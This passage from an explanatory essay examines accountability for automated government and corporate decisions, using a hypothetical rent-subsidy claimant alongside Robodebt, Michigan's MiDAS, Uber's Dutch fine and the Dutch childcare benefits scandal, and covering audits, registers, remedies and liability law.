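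In December 2019, a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption helped the Post Office secure convictions, but it was not the only cause. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known about serious problems with Horizon and had failed to disclose them. A prosecutor who hides the error log could also mislead a court under the old rule.

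A better rule would therefore also cover disclosure. Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2021 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults, audit reports and change records. The Ministry of Justice did not open a call for evidence on the presumption until January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's findings about Horizon.

If the city prosecuted the claimant for fraud, the figure of 2,400 would show another limit of the presumption. Every computer involved had worked as designed, including the software that attached a stranger's income to her claim. A court could accept that the system was "working properly" and still convict the wrong person, so her lawyer would do better to ask how the city knew the income was hers.

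### What an outside auditor has to see

An auditor can look for the 158 people who never appealed, but how many the auditor finds depends heavily on what the city provides. An auditor who has only the model's outputs can compare them for different people. Kun describes the classic method, in which two matched testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. This method works for a job site or a shop, but it works badly for a rent subsidy because the testers would have to submit false claims.

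With access to the model, the auditor can run thousands of invented claims, changing one detail at a time, which would show how much a recent move adds to the score and how many people score just above 0.70. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also have access to a model's internal workings and to documents about its data and development. An auditor who can only enter inputs and see outputs may miss faults that appear in rare cases, and can seldom explain those they find.

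Testing the model would not reveal that a claimant's file contained the wrong income. An auditor needs the decision records and the original documents for a sample of claims to find that kind of error. Interviews with staff would reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as a manager telling officers to process 30 claims an hour.

Journalists have occasionally found out more than official auditors. In 2023 *WIRED* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1 based on 315 pieces of information. The reporters had obtained the model and its training data, so they could change one detail about a person and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise it. Rotterdam had stopped using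 the model in 2021, after criticism from its own audit office. The city deserves some credit for sharing the model when other places refused.

An auditor whom the city chooses and pays has an obvious reason to be lenient. The city can also limit the audit to whether the model is accurate overall, which will get a more comfortable answer than asking how many people the city wrongly cut off. Under New York City's law, employers choose their auditors and decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may have broken the law or decided that it didn't apply to them, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

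Even a thorough audit changes nothing unless someone acts on it. Kun discusses a study by Victor Ojewale and colleagues, who reviewed 435 tools for auditing AI and divided auditing into seven stages. The last stage is advocacy, in which auditors publicise their findings and hope that others will apply pressure. An audit report is most valuable to the claimant as evidence at the tribunal.

### Finding out that a model exists

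These outsiders cannot examine a system they have never heard of, so some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. An entry typically lists the system's purpose, its supplier, the kinds of data it uses and the role of staff in the decision. A tenants' union could learn from an entry that the city scores claims and then request the test results under freedom of information law, but the entry would contain nothing about the claimant's 2,400.

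Registers have been slow to fill. The Netherlands launched a national one in December 2022. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024, public bodies reported 433 AI systems, but only 5 per cent of them were on the register. In the UK, a committee of MPs found that the government had published 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after it made them compulsory for central departments. English councils, which decide housing benefit claims, did not have to publish any.

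## What follows when the decision was wrong?

Suppose the claimant takes her payslips to a tribunal, which finds in March 2027 that the income in her file belonged to someone else. The city restarts her subsidy of 600 a month and repays the 1,800 it has withheld since December. By then her landlord has charged her 120 in late fees, and the city's software still matches people to tax records by name and date of birth.

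The 1,800 is an incomplete remedy because it doesn't cover the late fees or three months of worry about eviction. System correction is a third consequence, alongside a remedy and a sanction. The city fixes whatever caused the mistake, then finds and reverses the other decisions it got wrong, because the fix alone helps only future claimants.

Each of these can happen without the others. The city could repay the claimant and leave the software unchanged, which would cost it little as long as few people appeal. Or it could start matching people by tax number in April and never tell anyone what had gone wrong.

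Repairing one fault may also fix less than it seems to. Suppose the bad matching attached the wrong income to ten claims, and eight of them were among the 176 subsidies that officers wrongly stopped. The other 168 people lost their money for different reasons, and the city would have to reopen all 970 stopped claims to find them all.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The system took someone's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

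Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then spent 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Their tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. The system would then flag A$13,000 as possible unreported income. If they couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded repayment, and it could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

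Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. A tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt, and the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. People who won at the tribunal had a remedy, but the scheme continued for everyone else. The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid.

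Refunds came fairly quickly after that. The government had returned A$707.9 million by the time of the first class-action settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 394,000 people, or less than A$300 each on average. The judge who approved it thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy.

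A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023 after obtaining material that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. They went back to court with a new claim that included misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a new one with another A$475 million in compensation. The government did not admit liability.

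About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case, the settlement averages about A$3,500 each, but individual payments will vary widely. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the likely fixed payment at A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid a false debt. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, with caps of A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. If a false debt contributed to someone's death, people close to them can claim for their own psychiatric illness.

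The lawyers running the scheme expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start making individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Somebody who received a false debt in 2015 could wait 13 years for an individually assessed payment. Anyone who missed the registration deadline gets nothing from the new fund, whereas the government had promised refunds to everyone who paid. The government also had to plan legislation to stop the payments counting as income, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported, since they might otherwise have reduced people's benefits.

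Sanctions on individuals were much lighter. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named only Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each run the department in charge. The Commission could not sanction either of them because both had left the public service. For five years, however, they must disclose the findings if asked when they seek public service work. The Commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four officials still in their jobs, one of whom retired before being sanctioned. The journalist Anthony Klan quotes the inquiry's report as describing such sanctions as "restorative", not punishment.

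The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*), but it opened an investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the investigators cleared the other four of corruption, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister at the time of the proposal.

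The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have heard their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak. An inquiry that compels people to answer may get a fuller account but prevent a later prosecution. The fuller account probably helped the people who had received false debts more than a prosecution would have, since the Royal Commission's evidence led to the A$475 million in compensation.

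### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had made a similar mistake from October 2013 with MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' records. It could also spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, which made honest claimants appear to have hidden income. The system sent people an online questionnaire, often through an account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

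Claimants' lawyers, journalists and the state's auditor together exposed the problem. The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and later reopened the old ones. In August 2017 it reported that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone had been wrong, as had 44 per cent of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Together that is about 44,000 wrong findings. Staff involvement clearly wasn't enough to prevent errors, though the gap between the two rates doesn't reliably measure how much it helped, because the cases may have differed in difficulty.

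The agency refunded about US$21 million. Compensation for the harm took much longer because Michigan's courts first had to decide whether people could sue the state for it. Grant Bauserman and others filed their case in September 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late and won on that point in 2017, but Michigan's Supreme Court revived most of the case in 2019. In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people could claim money from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. Three months later the state agreed to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

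The agency's director moved to another state job in January 2017, and no official is known to have faced a penalty. Claimants waited more than eight years for compensation, which came after most of the corrections to the system and so did not prompt the original repair.

### Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

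Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* that Uber's software flagged some drivers for apparently taking detours to raise the fare, and others for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The EDPB confirms that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

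The authority did not need to show that any particular driver was innocent. Some may have inflated their fares, but Uber was still not allowed to leave the decision to software. The fine goes to the Dutch state, not to the drivers. Divided among the 171 complainants, it would come to about €4.8 million each. To be compensated for lost income, the drivers have to bring their own claims.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Uber |
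|---|---|---|---|
| How many people | About 433,000 | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | 171 complainants, and an unknown number of others |
| What error | Average income treated as actual income | False findings of fraud | Accounts closed without meaningful human involvement |
| How long it lasted | Four years and four months | 22 months without human review | Incidents from 2018 to 2022 |
| Who exposed it | Claimants, tribunal members and lawyers, then a Royal Commission | Lawyers, journalists and the state auditor | Drivers and a human rights group |
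| What people received | Refunds, then shares of A$112 million and A$475 million | Refunds, then shares of US$20 million | Nothing from the fine |
| Who paid a penalty | A few officials, through fines or demotions | No official is known to have done so | Uber, if its appeal fails |

In all three cases, outsiders had to do much of the work of exposing the error, although the organisation already held the data that would have revealed it.

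### Who can sue, and who can only complain

Only the state's attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. A breach counts as a deceptive trade practice, for which a court can impose a civil penalty of up to US$20,000 per violation. If the attorney general thinks the company can fix the breach, the office must send a notice and wait 60 days before taking action. It can skip this step for companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the notice requirement expires on 1 January 2030.

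The law does not define a cure. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant on the basis of a screening score and never tells her that the score was used. The landlord might send the missing notice on day 59 and avoid a penalty, even though somebody else now lives in the flat. The tenant cannot sue over the notice, but she keeps any rights she already had, such as a discrimination claim. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many cure periods it has offered, which will show whether companies face much risk of enforcement.

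The GDPR provides for both fines and compensation. For the most serious breaches, regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uber's fine is roughly 2 per cent of its annual revenue. Member states may exempt public authorities, so a European city might face no fine. Where public authorities are not exempt, a fine can move public money from one part of the state to another, as it did in 2021 when the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of data in the childcare benefits scandal.

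Article 82 of the GDPR lets individuals claim compensation for financial loss and for harm such as distress. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone is not enough and the person must prove damage, however minor. In an EU country, the rent-subsidy claimant might not need to argue about the officer's two minutes, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and the city used somebody else's income. She could claim the 120 in late fees and compensation for distress. To avoid liability, the city would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for what went wrong.

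She would have more trouble claiming against the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But the directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

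A lost rent subsidy is pure economic loss, as is a refused loan or job. The directive could cover a hospital patient who was sent home with a treatable infection because a diagnostic system was defective. It could also cover the claimant if losing her home caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but she would have to link the injury to a defect in the model, which had worked as designed. Timing is another obstacle, because the directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and version 3.2 went live in November.

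In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. If a claimant showed that a deployer had broken a relevant duty, such as following the system's instructions, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These rules would have made it easier for someone with a purely financial loss to prove her case, though she would still have needed a national law that compensated that loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person with such a loss now has to rely on ordinary national rules, which usually require her to prove both the fault and its effect.

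American patients are testing whether a contract can fill such gaps. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of Medicare Advantage patients allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims as barred by Medicare law but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court could decide whether it had kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's own coverage rules. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true, and the case moved on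 to the exchange of evidence.

The families also allege that more than 90 per cent of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. Like other appeal rates, this figure is weak evidence about refusals that nobody appealed.

### Whether penalties make organisations hide their mistakes

Critics of heavy penalties worry that people who fear punishment will hide errors or spend their time on paperwork to protect themselves. Medicine offers some good evidence of defensive behaviour. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue for malpractice but other patients could. Hospital care for patients who could not sue cost about 5 per cent less, with no measurable harm to their health. The extra spending on other patients seems to have protected doctors more than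 patients. A housing officer who feared a personal fine might likewise add pages to every file without checking incomes more carefully.

After hackers stole data on 57 million people in 2016, Uber paid them US$100,000 and kept the theft secret for a year, while an American regulator was already investigating its security. The Dutch authority fined Uber €600,000 in 2018 for reporting the breach too late, and an American jury later convicted the company's former security chief of obstructing the investigation.

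Robodebt makes the objection look less convincing. The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, yet officials still misled the Ombudsman's office. Wilson did so in 2017, and in March 2019 Leon described the department's legal position as "not uncertain", which the Australian Public Service Commission found to be a misrepresentation. The Commission also found that Campbell had created and allowed a culture that kept problems from being properly considered. Even when no regulator is threatening a fine, staff can hide errors out of loyalty, ambition or fear of an angry minister.

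Fear of an employer may silence people more effectively than fear of a regulator. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that a staff member at the agency alleges she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission. If her allegation is true, the agency punished the kind of disclosure that might have ended robodebt earlier.

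The difference between the penalties for reported and hidden errors matters at least as much as their size. Suppose the city is fined 100,000 for each error if it reports the error or if outsiders discover it, and outsiders discover one hidden error in ten. Hiding an error then costs the city 10,000 on average, while reporting one costs 100,000. Now suppose the fine is 20,000 for an error the city reports and repairs, and 300,000 for a hidden error that outsiders discover. Hiding an error then costs 30,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper. But if outsiders discover only one hidden error in twenty, that average falls to 15,000 and hiding is cheaper again. A regulator that offers leniency therefore still needs to carry out its own checks.

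Under the GDPR, regulators setting a fine must consider whether the organisation itself reported the breach and what it did to limit the damage. Colorado's cure period also rewards prompt repair, but even if the company said nothing until it received the attorney general's letter.

Paying people promptly may also make organisations more open. The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline. Still, openness did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers tend to fear.

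This evidence suggests that the city should repay the claimant as soon as it confirms the mistake, without waiting to decide who was to blame. It also suggests protecting officers who report honest errors and keeping the harshest sanctions for managers who hide them. The opposite happened in Robodebt, where senior staff ignored concerns raised by junior staff, and the most senior officials left before anyone could sanction them.

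### Whether penalties changed anything

An honest explanation can have a large effect if somebody else can act on it. People who say that answerability without consequences changes nothing can fairly point to Robodebt, which ran for more than two years after the Ombudsman investigated it in 2017, even though tribunal members kept ruling against income averaging. But the Royal Commission could not impose a penalty either, and its evidence still led to hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation.

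Outside AI, there is reasonable evidence that penalties can improve conduct. Amelia Haviland and colleagues studied safety inspections of factories in Pennsylvania and reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 19 to 24 per cent a year in the two years after an inspection that ended in a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had no such effect. The result held only for workplaces with 20 to 250 employees, and inspectors do not impose penalties at random, but it suggests that inspection alone was not enough to reduce injuries.

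Small penalties can backfire. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated it as a fee for extra childcare. A city that saves 500,000 a year by stopping subsidies might likewise treat a fine of 50,000 as the price of doing so.

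Nothing comparable exists for the three cases in the table. The conduct Uber was fined for ended in 2022, four years before the fine, so it is hard to see how the fine could have stopped it. The drivers' complaints and lawsuits, or the prospect of a penalty, may have helped end it. Uber had also received Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). Both came in 2024 and concerned different breaches, so they are not evidence that fines failed to change this practice.

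Michigan's case is less encouraging. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015 while facing a lawsuit and bad publicity, which suggests that outside pressure worked. But that change did not keep it from collecting alleged overpayments from people whose challenges it had not yet decided, and in 2022 a judge had to order it to stop.

In Australia, the Public Service Commissioner said in 2024 that the Royal Commission and the knowledge that officials would have to answer for their work had "shifted behaviour in the public sector", but the statement included no measurements. Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek write in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. These reforms may well prevent another Robodebt, but the number of accepted recommendations does not show whether they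 will. A better test would be whether agencies now stop a practice sooner after a tribunal has rejected it.

### What the city could show

An outsider can check whether anything followed from the claimant's case by asking the city for dated evidence. The entries below are invented.

| Evidence | What the city could produce | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error log | "9 March 2027: wrong person's income, matched on name and date of birth" | Whether staff also log errors that nobody appealed |
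| Reopened cases | All 970 stopped claims reviewed by 30 June, and 176 decisions reversed | Who chose which claims to reopen, and whether the reviewers saw the score |
| Repayment dates | 1,800 paid on 16 March and 120 on 2 April | When the money reached her account, not when the city approved it |
| Published correction | A notice giving the cause, the number of people affected and the repair | Whether those people also received letters |
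| Penalty paid | A receipt, with the date and the budget that paid it | Whether an appeal or a settlement reduced the amount |

A city could repay one claimant within a week and still have nothing to enter in the second row, which is the only row that includes people who never complained. The ombudsman should therefore ask for that row first.

The date of a reported penalty matters because the final amount can be lower than the one first announced. In July 2019 the UK's data protection regulator said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach. Fifteen months later, after considering the airline's arguments and the pandemic's effect on its business, the regulator fined it £20 million.

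## Can a decision meet every condition and still be unaccountable?

Suppose the city fixes every problem. It keeps a full record of each claim, its officers read the payslips and can overrule the score, and it repays people promptly after a mistake. It also has a rule that anyone who misreports any income must repay the whole year's subsidy. Last March the claimant earned 50 more than she declared, so she owes 7,200. She can find out who decided this and on what grounds, and a tribunal will check that the officer applied the rule correctly. Because the officer did, the tribunal's check won't reduce what she owes.

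### A harsh rule, correctly applied

Thousands of Dutch parents were in a similar position. Under a law passed in 2005, the tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost themselves and be able to prove it. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, describes the administration's "all or nothing" approach. Parents who could not prove part of the spending had to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes about €30,000, and often for several years at once. In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised the administration to assess each case individually, but it did not.

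From 2011, the administration used a self-learning model to select applications for close examination. One of the model's many indicators was citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority later found its use discriminatory. But officials had chosen the all-or-nothing rule themselves.

Parents could go to court, and some won at first, but the administration appealed to the judicial division of the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest court for such cases. The division accepted the rule from 2011 until October 2019. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021), the division's review of its own conduct, counts 1,591 rulings on childcare benefit between 2008 and 2020, about 1,000 of them on decisions that cut the benefit to zero. In one much-quoted case, which the court has since qualified, a parent could not account for €190 out of €17,061 and had to repay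 thousands.

Judges in Rotterdam had been weighing the size of the parent's mistake against the size of the debt, and they wrote to the higher court, the Raad van State, about it. Its judges discussed the letter in 2014 but never answered it. They later encouraged settlements to soften the worst results. The settlements helped individual parents, but the Raad van State now thinks they may have kept it from abandoning the rule.

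Other warnings had little effect. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and a legal adviser at the tax administration, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo about serious problems in the system. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020. By then the court had changed its position and ruled, on 23 October 2019, that repayments had to be proportionate. The Venice Commission thought the administration could have read the law this way from the start.

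A Dutch parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that MPs and journalists had pushed for tough fraud policy and that the administrative courts had ignored the policy's devastating results. It warned that the underlying patterns persisted.

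The scandal is only a partial test of the four conditions, because the administration failed several of them. Between 2012 and 2019 it labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence. In 94 per cent of these cases the label was unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents the grounds. Better records would have exposed those labels, but they would not have helped a parent who could not prove a payment, even one with a complete file and a court hearing.

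The best defence of the Dutch system is that it did correct itself. The Council of Europe's press release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) says that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work". Lawyers, journalists, the ombudsman and individual MPs kept pressing, and the growing number of similar appeals helped change the judges' minds. But the correction took eight years, and families are still waiting for redress. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a foundation handling claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month, but needed to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. The minister trying to speed this up is Palmen, who wrote the memo. In November a court in The Hague published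 a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one of these parents, according to the MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

For years the highest court would not consider whether the all-or-nothing rule was fair to the individual parent. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers what should count as a good enough justification. Suppose a bank explains how its model scored a customer and why it trusts the model, but the customer is not persuaded. Accountability may become a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but letting the customer's standards prevail would mean anyone could block even an accurate and fair system.

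Binns answers with "public reason", the idea from political philosophy that people who impose rules on others must justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or politics. Binns applies this to factual assumptions as well as moral ones, so the bank might have to defend its error rates and its use of correlations that may not reflect causes. The test also rules out some complaints. For example, a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion could not reasonably object when a fairer scoring system ended his advantage.

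One objection is that democratic laws already have to pass this test. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will behave, and that having to justify a particular system forces its deployer to spell out what it is for. Another objection is that some models are too opaque to justify. Binns suggests that if a deployer can only say that a neural network produced the result, the justification may fail by default.

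In the Dutch case, the tax administration argued that if parents who skipped their own contribution had to repay only that amount, they would have no financial reason to pay it. Preventing fraud and treating parents alike are reasons almost anyone can accept, and they justify some penalty. But public reason rules out this penalty only if it also requires the burden to be proportionate, which the judges began to consider in 2019. Widely shared values can also be harsh. When politicians and newspapers are all demanding toughness, a rule that ruins people may look reasonable to nearly everyone else.

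Binns deliberately doesn't specify the shared principles, so the claimant couldn't win at a tribunal by citing the theory. But an ombudsman could use it to ask whether the city can defend the rule to someone who owes 7,200 because of a mistake of 50.

### A wrong that no single file shows

The city's officers wrongly stopped 176 subsidies. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants were born abroad and the wrong decisions divide as follows.

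| | Claims | Wrongly stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| Born in the country | 9,000 | 144 | 1.6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 176 | 1.8% |

People born abroad wrongly lost their subsidy twice as often as people born in the country, yet each of the 32 files contains a plausible reason for the decision. One claimant's name had two spellings, another sent a foreign bank statement the officer could not interpret, and a third misunderstood a letter and missed a deadline. A tribunal might reverse all three decisions without anyone noticing a pattern.

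A small audit would not find the disparity either. A random sample of 100 stopped claims would include about 18 wrong decisions, of which about three would concern people born abroad, compared with about two if there were no disparity. To detect the difference, the auditor would need to re-examine all 970 stopped claims or deliberately sample more claims from people born abroad. Across all 970 claims, chance alone would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time.

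The auditor could then compare the groups at each stage. If the model wrongly flagged both groups equally often but officers caught fewer of its mistakes about people born abroad, the city should look at its officers and letters before it retrains the model. The comparison should include only people who were entitled to the subsidy, since nobody else can lose it wrongly. The auditor can't make this comparison if the city doesn't know who was born abroad, so a deployer that avoids collecting such data to protect people may be unable to tell whether it is treating them fairly.

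American courts struggle with this kind of harm because they look for an individual injury. Metcalf and colleagues point out that even a successful plaintiff has no legal way to have biased training data thrown out. In February 2020 a Dutch court went further, ruling against the legal basis for SyRI, a government system that combined people's data to look for welfare fraud. The campaign groups and trade union that brought the case did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person.

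Computers also make these patterns easier to find. The Venice Commission notes that bias in past human decisions normally stays hidden unless somebody aggregates the decisions, as developers do when they train a model. It suggests keeping anonymised training data so that others can look for bias later. A city with good digital records has less excuse for missing these patterns than one that would have to compare 10,000 paper files.

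### Compliance as ritual

A city could publish such a comparison every year and change nothing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread through British public services. Auditors could not inspect all of an organisation's work, so they increasingly inspected its systems for checking itself. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The organisation might produce paperwork for the auditors while its staff carried on as before, or staff might start to concentrate on whatever the auditors measured.

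A law can require an audit without requiring any particular result. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but sets no minimum ratio for passing. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the women's ratio is 15% ÷ 20%, or 0.75. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but under the New York law an employer can publish the 0.75, keep using the tool and still comply.

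Few employers publish even that. Wright and colleagues found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers, and only 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the tool. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies thought theirs were exempt, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and suppliers.

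A judge can still accept ritual compliance as evidence of fairness. Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 US federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 for *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They found that judges increasingly treated the existence of anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as a sign that an employer had behaved fairly, without asking whether those measures worked. A city with all its forms in order might benefit in the same way. Cooper and colleagues likewise warn that audits and documentation standards do not guarantee accountability on their own, though they give outsiders something to measure conduct against.

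But some audits do lead companies to improve their software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They found that it made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of these women respectively.

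The companies may have improved mainly what the researchers measured, which was Power's second worry. But the researchers chose the question, tested the products without needing permission and published the companies' names. New York's law leaves such choices largely to the employers. Who makes those choices probably matters more than how thorough the paperwork is.

### Nobody asked the claimants

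The city had already decided to use a model to score people like the claimant when she received her letter. She could challenge her score, but nobody had asked her whether the city should do this. People affected by a system can influence the decision to adopt it in roughly three ways.

| | Who takes part | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior impact assessment | The deployer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Nothing, unless approval depends on it | The deployer assesses its own plan |
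| Public participation | Claimants or their representatives | Usually nothing, because they only advise | The deployer can listen politely and carry on |
| Refusal to deploy | Whoever controls the decision | The whole system | This is usually the deployer |

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights.

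Amsterdam tried all three with Smart Check, a model meant to choose which welfare applications the city should investigate. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published an account of the project based on documents and data from the city. The developers chose a type of model that people could follow. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and left out nationality and gender. The city also sought outside advice and tested the model for bias before using it.

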